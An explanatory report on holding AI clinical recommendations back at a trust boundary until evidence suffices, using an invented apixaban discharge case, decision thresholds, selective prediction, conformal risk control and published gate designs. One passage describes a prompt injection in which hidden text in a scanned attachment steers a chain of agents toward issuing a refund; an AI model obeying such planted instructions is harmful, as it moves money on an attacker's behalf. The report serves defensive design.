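# Holding AI Recommendations Back From Action Until the Evidence Supports Their Consequences

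## What it means to hold an AI recommendation back from action

A large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of writing to generate text, can read a patient's record and recommend what to do next. An AI agent is such a model connected to other software so that it can also send messages, file notes or place orders. Holding a recommendation back means keeping the step it proposes from taking effect until more evidence arrives or someone with the authority to decide has done so. This can happen at the trust boundary, the point in the workflow where the AI's output, until then only text, may begin to affect a decision, a record or a patient. The gate is whatever checks the output there, whether software rules, a second model or a person.

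In an invented case, a 78-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. She has taken the blood thinner apixaban for years to prevent a stroke. She comes into hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer, and the admitting doctor stops the apixaban. On day 2 a gastroenterologist treats the ulcer through an endoscope. On day 3 he writes in a free-text chart note that restarting apixaban could be considered a week after the procedure if her blood count holds. Her last blood count is from day 4.

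On day 6 the patient is well enough to go home, and an AI agent prepares the discharge. It compares the medicines she took at home with the ward list, which hospitals call medication reconciliation, and finds that apixaban is missing from the ward list. It proposes restarting apixaban that evening at 5 mg twice a day, and attaches a fourteen-month-old letter from a cardiologist recommending this dose for life.

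The proposal is well written and the letter is authentic, but nobody has decided to restart apixaban. The only specialist who has written about it since the bleed advised waiting, and restarting only if certain conditions are met. Leaving her off the drug is also dangerous because her stroke risk goes untreated, and a mistake either way could do her lasting harm.

### Output, decision, action

Three things must happen before the patient takes a tablet. First, the model writes "restart apixaban". Then a person or a system adopts that as the plan. For example, a junior doctor might click "accept", or planning software might add the step to its own list. Finally, a prescription reaches the pharmacy. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) treat these steps as separate events (output, decision and action) and ask for a separate control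 on each.

Their example comes from a land-records office. A citizen's scanned attachment contains hidden text that orders a refund of 5,000 rupees. One agent faithfully summarises the attachment, a second drafts the case closure from the summary, and a third holds the refund tool. No component malfunctions, but the hidden instruction still reaches software that can move money. If a system passes the model's text straight to a tool as a command, the three events become one, and Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that such a system has no governance at all, whatever filters surround it. Their book is a preprint and the vocabulary is their own, but clinical writers make much the same distinction. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) places a safety boundary between a system that suggests a course of action and one that executes it, for example by updating a medication list. It adds that most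 academic medical centres wrote their governance rules for systems that suggest. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise treats drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing one autonomously as different levels of agency.

Filing a note is an action, just as placing an order or writing a prescription is. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI scribe, software that writes up a consultation, whose note leaves out that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. An automated judge with no criterion for follow-up instructions passes the note, which enters the record, and the next clinician will read a chart without the warning. Similarly, the discharge agent could do damage without access to the pharmacy by writing "apixaban: continue" in the summary that goes to the family doctor.

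### Why fluent text is weak evidence

Good writing would be evidence of a correct recommendation if correct recommendations came out well written more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule puts it this way:

odds(correct, given fluent) = odds(correct) × P(fluent if correct) / P(fluent if wrong)

A language model writes its wrong answers about as smoothly as its right ones, so the fraction is close to 1 and good writing barely changes the odds that an answer is right. If four in five of the agent's restart proposals are right, about four in five of the well-written ones are too. Good writing is probably a more reliable cue when a person is the writer, since a doctor who has not looked at the chart tends to write a vaguer note. That may be why readers keep relying on it.

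Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Between Knowledge and Care*, call the effect the fluency illusion, in which polished language conveys an authority that the clinical content does not support. They gathered 784 questions that 21 people with type 2 diabetes had put to AI tools, some paraphrased from memory. Seven endocrinologists then scored four AI systems' answers to questions based on that collection. The systems did well on facts and lifestyle advice but consistently worse on reasoning about medication. On average, the patients rated the tools they had used 9.05 out of 10 for convenience and 8.14 for general satisfaction. The study identifies a pattern, but with only seven raters and one disease it cannot show how common that pattern is. It is still relevant to the apixaban proposal, which required reasoning about medication.

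Attaching a source to a recommendation is of limited help, because the source may not support it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece with no experiment of its own, uses the phrase "legitimacy laundering" for cases where retrieved documents lend authority to a conclusion that the cited passages do not justify. The cardiologist's letter is an example, because it recommended apixaban before the patient had bled.

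### Three questions of grounding

Grounding is the support that identifiable sources, such as the patient record, a guideline or a measurement, give to a recommendation. To assess it, a reviewer can ask whether the source contains the cited claim, whether it applies to this patient now, and whether it is strong enough evidence for the consequences of acting on the recommendation. These questions are more useful than asking only whether the citation is correct, which is what people often mean by grounding.

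**Does the source say this?** In the discharge case, it does. The letter recommends the drug for life at the proposed dose. Language models have become good at this kind of work. *Fast information and slow evidence in the large language models era* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy above 98% for extracting pre-specified items from a supplied text. Longer summaries are harder. An evaluation of ChatEHR, a chatbot that Stanford Health Care offers its clinicians, found 0.73 hallucinations (statements without a basis in the source) and 1.6 inaccuracies per generated summary, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column*, so even this question needs to be asked every time.

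**Does it apply to this patient now?** The proposal fails this check because the letter predates the bleed and the later note rules out a restart before day 9. The agent also misread the medicine's absence from the ward list. A medicine can be missing because someone forgot it, because a doctor paused it or because a doctor stopped it for good, and the list looks the same in all three cases. *Logit-Boundary Geometric Belief Interfaces and Sparse Sheaf-Enclave Protocols* (2026), a proposed design for exchanging health records, deals with a similar ambiguity by making the model choose from fixed categories, so that "no allergy documented" and "refuted" are different answers. Similar categories for missing medicines would have forced the agent to choose "forgotten", and a check could then have compared that claim with the chart.

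Access controls do not establish fit either. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* points out that a system fully authorised to read data can still send it to a model approved for another population or a display tied to the wrong visit. Timing matters too, because an agent that checks the chart in the morning and sends the prescription in the afternoon may be acting on outdated information, a problem security engineers call time-of-check to time-of-use.

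Wu and colleagues leave judgements of fit to clinicians because text that a model generates from an authoritative source is not automatically authoritative itself. They call such text information, and count it as evidence only after it has been appraised. When language models tried one part of that appraisal, rating studies for risk of bias, they matched the judgements of experts at Cochrane, the systematic-review organisation, in 57–70% of domains. The models tested were older than the July 2026 article, so the figure may have risen since. Still, it is far below the 98% for quoting sources, which suggests that how well a model quotes a source is a poor guide to how well it can weigh one.

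**Is it enough for this consequence?** How much evidence an action needs depends on how severe the harm would be if the action turned out wrong, how soon it would come and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose the case has reached day 9 and nobody has taken a new blood count. The gastroenterologist's note now applies, because it concerns this patient, it postdates the bleed and the week is up. That is plenty of support for a message telling the doctor that a decision is due, since a needless message takes her only a minute. It is too little for a prescription, because the condition about the blood count remains unchecked and "could be considered" is not a decision.

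The answer to the third question therefore depends on what happens next, and nobody can find it by reading the recommendation more closely. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) advises hospitals to ask what evidence is sufficient for the next level of action instead of whether a system is intelligent enough. Decision theory can turn that question into a numerical threshold. Reversibility needs particular care because, as Darapaneni and colleagues observe, whether an action is reversible is a judgement about the world, not about the database. The hospital can cancel the prescription the next morning, but the patient has already swallowed the evening's tablet.

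### Where the term comes from

"Trust boundary" is a term from threat modelling, the practice of drawing a software system and looking for places where an attacker could do harm. Microsoft's training page *Trust boundary* describes it as a dotted line or box marking where data crosses between zones of different trust. Examples include a firewall and a connection to a third-party service. The Shostack + Friends Blog post *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* reports that the term is missing from the first edition of Howard and LeBlanc's *Writing Secure Code* (2002) but defined in the second (2003), and that Swiderski and Snyder prefer "privilege boundaries" in *Threat Modeling* (2004).

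Security engineers have never quite agreed on what "trust boundary" means. A forum post, *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?*, cites an industry report for 2024–2025 in which 72% of organisations used trust boundaries in their models and 64% of people shared the most common definition, a group of things that trust each other to the same degree. *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, instead uses the boundary to show that some control separates two parties, and says the control makes the boundary real. A later post there, *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, explains that the new edition of its author's textbook says only "boundary" because some learners got stuck on what "trust" meant. The textbook uses the word loosely for the location, the policy that applies there and the system that enforces the policy.

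When an AI agent calls a tool, text produced by a model reaches software that has its own permissions and side effects. Darapaneni and colleagues describe that call as crossing a trust boundary. Security operations teams face a similar problem. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes a broker that lets the AI plan a database search but runs the search only after validation. This requirement covers even searches that change no data, because a badly formed search can still expose sensitive fields or mislead the analyst who reads the result.

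The term "action boundary" has no single founding text in clinical writing, and its usage varies. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026), a design for connecting agents to medical devices, puts the language model "outside the trusted boundary", where it may inspect, summarise or propose. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) places an "action boundary" between a proposed change to the record and its execution. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework that makes no claim of proven clinical benefit, puts its check at the same point but does not use the term. In *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, the boundary is psychological, as therapists were content to brainstorm with generative AI but much warier of letting it write official notes.

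In this report, the trust boundary is the point in a workflow where an AI output may begin to affect a decision, a record or a patient. Crossing it requires a check. This definition is close to the radiology usage but broader, because it also covers a recommendation that reaches a clinician who will act on it.

Human-factors researchers had long asked how much of a task to give to a machine. A scale from 1978 had ten steps, from human control to computer autonomy. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced this single scale with four functions that designers can each automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. The discharge agent acquires information when it reads the two medicine lists, analyses it when it compares them, and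 selects an action when it settles on a restart. A hospital can let it do all three unaided and still leave the implementation, which is the prescription, to a person. The model's criteria for choosing a level of automation include how serious a decision's consequences would be, which is the third grounding question in different words. Parasuraman and colleagues also caution that automation changes human work and does not merely replace it. A doctor who reviews a finished restart proposal is doing a different job from one who reconciles the lists herself, and she may accept the proposal too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

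"Clinical operations" also has two meanings. In a hospital it covers the running of care, including admissions, orders, discharges, referrals and dealings with insurers. In the drug industry it usually means running clinical trials, from recruiting participants to monitoring their data. This report covers both, and the boundary can be different in each. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* argues that an academic medical centre contains four settings for AI, including care and research, each with its own risks, regulatory duties and leadership. If the woman with the ulcer were also in a trial, the protocol might forbid apixaban altogether, and her discharging doctor would have to involve the trial's investigator before restarting it.

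### Holds, abstentions, warnings and rejections

A hold leaves the proposal intact but prevents it from taking effect. On day 6, the agent's draft stays in the discharge file, the pharmacy receives nothing, and the gate lists a fresh blood count and a doctor's decision as missing.

An abstention comes earlier and from the AI system itself. For example, an agent that finds a conflict between the letter and the gastroenterologist's note makes no recommendation. Kasneci and Kasneci want systems to abstain whenever the retrieved record is weak or contradictory. But abstention depends on the agent detecting the problem, and in the discharge case it never detected a conflict. A gate can hold a proposal even when the model states it with complete confidence.

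A warning label lets the action go ahead with a caution attached. For example, the pharmacy still receives the prescription, but it is marked "recent bleed". *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* notes that an alert alone does not necessarily change what a system may do. It proposes that once a patient's condition has materially changed, the software should automatically suspend or narrow the agent's permissions until a person has reassessed the case. A displayed confidence score has a further limitation. It indicates how uncertain one output is, but *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues that this does not establish whether the system is appropriate for the case at all.

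A rejection ends the proposal. It suits evidence that is wrong rather than incomplete, for example if the cardiologist's letter belonged to another patient with the same surname. In practice, a rejection can work much like a hold. The software in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* returns a rejected action to the agent with a short reason code and allows at most two corrections before the refusal becomes final.

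A hold also needs someone responsible for it and a date for review. Without them, the woman goes home on day 6 with apixaban neither restarted nor formally stopped, and she stays off the drug although no doctor decided she should. If a blood count on day 9 is steady and her doctor would restart the drug if asked, every further day of waiting is a false hold, meaning that the gate is delaying a correct and useful action. If the gate had let the prescription through on day 6, that would have been an unsafe release.

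## Decision theory: how much evidence an action needs

Suppose that a proposed action brings a benefit B if it is correct and does harm H if it is wrong. Both are differences from what would have happened without the action, on a single scale such as days of healthy life. If p is the probability that the action is correct, acting is worth, on average,

pB − (1 − p)H

Doing nothing is worth 0 on this scale, so acting is the better choice when

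p > H / (H + B)

With B = 10 and H = 40, the threshold is 40/50, or 80%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. An action that can do as much harm as good needs a more than 50% chance of being correct, and one that can do 99 times as much harm as good needs a more than 99% chance. That is why, on day 9 of the apixaban case, the same chart can be enough evidence for a message to the doctor but not for a prescription.

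### Where the threshold comes from

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this reasoning to medicine in 1975, for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. They defined B as the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H as the net harm of treating someone who does not. They wrote the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(H + B). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extremes. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

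*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) considers a decision similar to the apixaban one, whether patients who have finished six to twelve months of treatment for a clot in a vein should continue with rivaroxaban, another blood thinner. In the trial it uses, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% on the drug, a reduction of about 81%. The drug raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when 0.81 times the patient's risk of another clot exceeds 4.8%, so the threshold is a risk of 5.9%. But patients disagree about how bad a bleed is. Some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the threshold is 0.3%.

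The same trial figures give a threshold of 83% if "disease" means having another clot, because the clot then counts once in the probability and again in the benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues call this double counting. A gate's designer could make the same mistake by counting a restart as correct only when it prevents a stroke, and then reducing B because strokes are rare.

Engineers arrived at a similar rule while working on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, so that a machine could decline to read a smudged character, which researchers call the reject option. He later derived the general relation between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states his rule in modern form. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has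 a loss of c, the machine should reject whenever its best answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. At c = 0.05, it should answer only when that probability is above 95%.

### Holding as a third choice

A gate can also hold the action and check it. Suppose the check is perfect and costs D in delay and reviewer time. Correct actions then go ahead late and wrong ones never happen, so holding is worth pB − D. This beats acting at once when

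D < (1 − p)H

The right-hand side is the average harm that the check prevents. With p = 0.9, B = 10 and H = 40, acting at once is worth 9 − 4 = 5. Holding is worth 7 if D = 2, but only 4 if D = 5. The 90% probability is above the 80% action threshold, so acting beats doing nothing in both cases, but holding is better still when D = 2.

Holding also has to beat doing nothing, which it does when p exceeds D/B. Together, the two conditions give a range of probabilities where holding is best:

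D/B < p < 1 − D/H

At D = 2 the range runs from 20% to 95%. At D = 5 it narrows to between 50% and 87.5%, and at D = 8 it closes at 80%, leaving only the original choice between acting and not acting. Pauker and Kassirer found the same structure for diagnostic tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They advised doctors to withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, test between that and a higher "test-treatment" threshold, and treat without further tests above the higher one. The upper end of the range is also the threshold in Chow's rule, with the penalty for a rejection expressed as a fraction of the harm of an error.

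Suppose an imperfect check blocks 80% of wrong actions and 10% of right ones. Of 100 proposals at p = 0.9, 81 of the 90 right ones and 2 of the 10 wrong ones get through. With a gain of 10 for each right action and a loss of 40 for each wrong one, the average value per proposal is (81 × 10 − 2 × 40)/100 = 7.3, before accounting for delay.

| Choice | D = 2 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 5 | 5 |
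| Hold for a perfect check | 7 | 4 |
| Hold for the imperfect check | 5.3 | 2.3 |

The imperfect check loses its advantage at D = 2.3, compared with D = 4 for the perfect one. Most of that drop occurs because good actions are so much more common than bad ones that the check blocks nine good actions for every eight bad ones it stops. The 80% and 10% rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure both for its own check.

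### Which facts are worth waiting for

A check is useful only if its result could change what happens next. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact before deciding. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces this idea to Howard in 1966. On day 9, a new blood count may justify a delay because it could change whether the woman should restart apixaban, while a second copy of the cardiologist's letter could not change that.

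*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures this by turning each test decision into an optimisation problem with some facts hidden. A solver then computes how much worse the decision could be if a given fact stays unknown. The test also includes facts that leave the best plan unchanged, so an agent gains nothing by asking about everything.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the principle to decide when an agent should interrupt a person with a question. Its method weighs the expected gain from an answer against the effort of giving one. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds, with a lead of up to 1.36 utility points when answering took a lot of effort.

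The calculation can also treat delay as a discount instead of a fixed D. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), an agent can answer a question immediately or search first, but searching multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, an agent that is 70% likely to be right should search only if the search would raise that to at least about 78%. A discount suits a treatment that works less well the later it starts, where delay does no harm if the treatment was wrong anyway. A fixed D suits the reviewer's time, which the hospital uses on every held case.

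### Coverage and error

Hospitals set rules for streams of recommendations and usually cannot estimate p separately for each one. Instead, a gate can give each recommendation a confidence score and release those above a cut-off. Researchers call this selective prediction, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it from Chow to a 2010 formulation by El-Yaniv and Wiener. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) define its two main measures in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system releases, and selective risk is the error rate among those outputs.

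Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the gate releases 700, of which 14 are wrong. Coverage is 70% and selective risk is 2%, down from 10% with no gate. The gate holds back 86 wrong recommendations, but also 214 right ones.

With B = 10 and H = 40 again, releasing everything is worth 5,000. Holding everything for a perfect check is worth 7,000 at D = 2 and 4,000 at D = 5. The selective gate, with a perfect check on the 300 it holds, is worth 7,840 at D = 2 and 6,940 at D = 5. So holding only the doubtful 300 can be better than releasing everything, even when the delay makes holding everything worse.

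*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that any valid gate must hold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs, where μ is the overall error rate and α is the error rate permitted among released outputs. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 2% means holding at least about 82 outputs in 1,000, and a gate could hold that few only if every output it held was wrong. The gate above holds 300 because its scores do not separate right from wrong cleanly. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) cites a much higher share from a test of models that describe images, in which keeping hallucinations below 5% meant withholding more than 80% of claims.

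*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways to score such a system, and the choice affects whether the gate appears to help. One measure counts the cases that the system correctly accepts or correctly rejects, which here is 686 + 86 = 772 out of 1,000. Having no gate scores 900, so the gate looks harmful. But this measure treats a false hold and an unsafe release as equally bad. An unsafe release should count for more when it does four times as much harm as a correct action does good.

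### Can the gate trust a confidence score?

Calibrated scores match how often the system is right, so nine in ten recommendations scored at 90% are correct. Chow's derivation assumes the true probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they usually are not in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were far off.

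The probabilities large language models give for their answers can be far from their actual accuracy. In *Jev in Medicine*, a preprint whose results they call preliminary, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol attach probabilities to its answers to 1,373 medical exam questions. The model gave 93% of its chosen answers a probability of at least 0.9, and 86% of those were right. It gave 180 of its 237 wrong answers a probability that high. When it gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, it was right only 41% of the time. With B = 10 and H = 40, acting on answers that are right 85% of the time gains 2.5 per action on average, while acting on answers that are right 41% of the time loses more than 19. The model also chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was the correct response.

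A well-calibrated score can still be useless. An AI system that gives every recommendation 90% and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but the gate cannot use its scores to choose between recommendations. A system that gives every right answer 0.61 and every wrong one 0.60 is badly calibrated, but its scores separate the two perfectly. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's results fit this. Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed options instead of writing text, was much better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol on the exam questions, yet both were about 94% accurate when each answered only the half or so of the questions where its confidence was highest. A gate that applies the H/(H + B) threshold needs scores that separate right recommendations from wrong ones and are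 calibrated well enough to show which have at least an 80% chance of being right.

Another common score is agreement, measured by having the system answer the same question many times and counting how often the answers match. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, tested this with small Qwen models on questions from medical entrance exams. Even when all 20 answers from the larger model agreed, they were right only 79% of the time, just under the threshold in the example. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) therefore proposes a gate that also checks how the answers came to agree, and tests a unanimous answer with counter-evidence.

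Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where similar patients have different right answers, from novelty, where the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. Many standard classifiers learn only how inputs relate to answers, so they can give a novel patient a confident score. Most confidence scores therefore cannot reveal errors caused by novelty, and a gate needs a separate check for it.

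### When the reviewer may be wrong too

Chow's rule refers the cases where the model is least confident to a person. That can be the wrong choice if the person finds the same cases hard. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a rare heart tracing, and the junior doctor on call is right 50% of the time. Deferring to the doctor makes a wrong decision more likely. For a routine dose, the model might be right 90% of the time and the pharmacist 99%, so deferring helps even though the model is more confident about the dose than about the tracing.

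Learning to defer means training a system to make this comparison case by case. Saketos and colleagues trace the idea to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), whose methods train the model and the deferral rule together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that the best rule does not simply defer where the model's uncertainty is highest. The paper also mentions work on multi-step tasks, where an irreversible early error makes timely deferral more valuable.

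The expert can also be a larger model. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each of an agent's actions, and if its uncertainty is above a threshold, a larger model reasons through the step from scratch. This costs less than using the large model throughout. But if both models are working from the same outdated letter, redoing the reasoning may not reveal the problem.

### What happens when the queue grows

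So far D has been a fixed number, but the delay depends on how many other cases are waiting. Suppose a reviewer can clear 12 cases an hour on average, and cases arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, where review times also vary at random, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (cases cleared per hour − cases arriving per hour)

This is 20 minutes at 9 arrivals an hour and 60 minutes at 11. A 22% rise in workload triples the delay, although the reviewer has spare time in both cases.

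If each minute of delay subtracts 0.1 on the scale used above, then D is 2 at 9 arrivals an hour and 6 at 11. At p = 0.9, holding for a perfect check is therefore worth 7 at the lower rate and 3 at the higher one, while acting at once is worth 5 at both. Holding is better than acting at once only below 10.5 arrivals an hour with the perfect check, and below about 9.4 with the imperfect one.

Even these limits are too generous, because each additional case also makes others wait. At 9 arrivals an hour, one more case adds about 80 minutes to the total time that all cases spend in the queue and under review. Its own time accounts for 20 of those minutes, and delays to other cases account for the other 60. At 11 arrivals an hour, one more case adds 12 hours. A gate based only on the average wait will therefore hold too many cases.

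Saketos and colleagues build this effect into their deferral rule, which compares the expected penalty for an error with the penalty for a review plus the extra congestion it causes. The rule therefore defers fewer cases as the backlog grows. Their experiments set the penalty at 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. By their formula, the best policy with these penalties never defers an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when nobody is waiting. They assume experts are always right and tested the method on exam and mathematics questions, so the figure is not a recommendation for hospitals.

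They also point out that the gate gets feedback on an answer only if it sends the answer to an expert. If it overestimates the accuracy of some type of answer, it releases every answer of that type and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. Until enough reviews have come in, their algorithm therefore uses a lower estimate of the model's accuracy than the reviews so far suggest. On the medical questions, they also tested a version that treated agreement between answers as the probability that an answer was correct. Its extra loss compared with the best possible policy was 20 to 65 times that of their best method.

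*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that when reviewers are limited, priority should depend on risk and also on whether a review could fix the problem, how much is at stake and how long the review takes. On the paper's benchmark, with enough capacity to review 20% of outputs, this ranking left about as many wrong answers in circulation as ranking by risk alone. It did better on the paper's other measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can correct.

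### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control uses past cases to set a gate's cut-off so that the average loss on new cases stays within a chosen limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues published it as a preprint in 2022. *CARE* (2026) states the theorem and applies the method to medical summaries.

For a gate, the procedure could work as follows. The hospital collects n past recommendations and establishes which were right. It gives each a loss of 1 if the gate would have released it wrongly and 0 otherwise. Raising the cut-off can only reduce these losses. The hospital then chooses the loosest cut-off for which

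(total losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. Adding 1 to the losses allows for the possibility that the next case will be an error. With 1,000 past cases and a limit of 2%, the cut-off may let through 19 errors, since 20/1,001 is just under 2%. The average loss on the next case is then at most 2%, whatever the quality of the scores. Poor scores only mean that the gate has to hold more.

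This limits wrong releases as a share of all recommendations. If 19 of 700 released recommendations are wrong, the error rate among those that reach a patient is 2.7%. To limit that rate instead, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper confidence bound for it at each possible cut-off and chooses the most permissive cut-off whose bound stays within the limit. The gate with 14 errors in 700 would not qualify for a 2% limit because, although its observed rate is 2%, its upper 95% bound is about 3.1%.

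The conformal guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones. A new version of the model, a new clinic or a change in the mix of patients can break this assumption.

The guarantee, when it holds, covers the average and not each patient. Suppose 50 of the 700 released recommendations concern patients with kidney failure, and 11 of those are wrong, compared with 3 of the other 650. The overall error rate is still 2%, but the rate in the kidney group is 22%, so releasing a recommendation for one of those patients is worth 7.8 − 8.8 = −1, which is worse than doing nothing. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) simulated moderate shifts in the mix of groups and found that a single overall cut-off exceeded the error limit for at least one group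 in 47% of trials.

A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each group if it has enough past cases in each. But patients will always differ in some way that the groups do not capture. Djulbegovic and colleagues make the same point about clinical trials, that researchers can measure risk in a group but nobody can know it with certainty for an individual.

### When nobody knows B, H or p

The formulas need numbers that hospitals often lack. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a woman with a BRCA1 mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, who is considering having both breasts removed as a precaution. The psychological and social harms are hard to quantify. For a new type of AI recommendation, hospitals may also have no record from which to estimate p.

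Rough values are often enough, because the threshold changes slowly. In the running example, halving H to 20 lowers the threshold from 80% to 67%, and doubling it to 80 raises the threshold to 89%. With any of these three values, a recommendation that is 95% likely to be right meets the threshold and one that is 50% likely does not. The choice among them matters only for recommendations that are between 67% and 89% likely to be right.

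Clinicians can also work backwards from a threshold to the balance of harm and benefit it implies. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes the threshold as the probability at which a physician is indifferent between treating and not treating. A doctor who would restart apixaban only if she were at least 95% sure is acting as if a wrong restart did 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If that ratio seems absurd to her, she can revise the threshold. Stated thresholds are an imperfect guide, though. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that physicians act above or below the levels the standard theory prescribes, and that some evidence fits regret-based theories better.

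Doing nothing has the value 0 in these formulas only because it is the baseline for the other options, and it can still be dangerous. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* compares the harm of leaving a sick person untreated with the harm of treating someone needlessly. For apixaban, B has to include the strokes the drug would prevent. If a designer leaves them out and sets B at 10 when it should be 40, the gate will require 80% certainty for an action that needs only 50%.

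D should include the same risk while the gate holds a proposal. One night without apixaban probably adds little to the woman's risk of a stroke, but several weeks could add a lot, so a single value of D can't be right for both. The gate also applies only to actions that the agent proposes. If the agent had never noticed that apixaban was missing from the ward list, it would have proposed nothing, and she would have gone home without the drug before anyone had considered whether she should take it.

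## Published designs: how a gate between proposal and action is built

A gate has to turn thresholds like H/(H + B) into checks that software can run on a patient's chart. Several research groups published designs for such gates in 2026. None covers every step the apixaban case needs, so the walk-through below combines features from several of them with rules for an invented hospital.

### From a proposal to a list of required evidence

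On day 6 the agent submits a form instead of a paragraph. The form gives the patient's hospital number, the drug, the dose, the time of the first tablet and the version of the chart the agent read. It also lists the reasons for the restart, with a pointer to the source of each. The gate needs this detail because an approval to "restart the blood thinner" could cover 2.5 mg or 5 mg, tonight or next week.

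*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the same requirement into EBL-Core, a set of rules for high-risk AI actions of any kind. An EBL-Core gate checks one action with every parameter fixed, not the plan or request behind it. *ClinGuard*, which a Duke University group designed for care coordination, likewise accepts text as an explanation but not as proof that anyone has acted.

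The gate then looks up how much damage a mistake would do and what evidence the hospital requires for that class of action. The invented hospital might have these three classes:

| Proposed action | Consequence if wrong | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the doctor that a decision is due | A wasted minute | A difference between the two medicine lists |
| "Apixaban: paused, review due" in the discharge summary | Misleads the next doctor until someone sends a correction | The stop order and the specialist's note |
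| Prescription for apixaban | A bleed, which nobody can undo | Specialist advice that covers today, a recent blood count and a doctor's recorded decision |

The gate has to determine the class from the action itself. If the agent chose the class, it might label the restart "continue home medicine" because it mistook the gap in the ward list for an oversight.

Hospitals also need to decide who may change these requirements. In EBL-Core, a local policy can add evidence requirements to the central policy but cannot remove or weaken any. A kidney ward could require a kidney test before a restart but could not drop the blood count. *ClinGuard* lets local staff move numerical cut-offs within a declared range but not switch off the rule that every claim needs a source.

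### Checking the justification claim by claim

The agent's justification is that a cardiologist put the patient on apixaban for life and the ward list omits it. The gate splits this into claims that can be true or false independently and adds the facts the prescription class requires. It then checks the chart for evidence of each.

| Claim | Where it comes from | What the chart holds | State |
|---|---|---|---|
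| She took apixaban 5 mg twice a day at home | Agent | A home medicine list that agrees | Valid |
| A cardiologist recommends it for life | Agent | A letter from before the bleed | Expired |
| The ward list omits it by mistake | Agent | The admitting doctor's stop order | Conflict |
| Specialist advice allows a restart today | Prescription class | A note that advises waiting until day 9 | Conflict |
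| Her blood count is holding | Prescription class | A count from day 4 | Expired |
| A doctor has decided to restart | Prescription class | Nothing | Missing |

The agent's output did not address the last three claims. A gate that checked only the agent's statements would catch false ones but miss omissions, which are more dangerous in this case.

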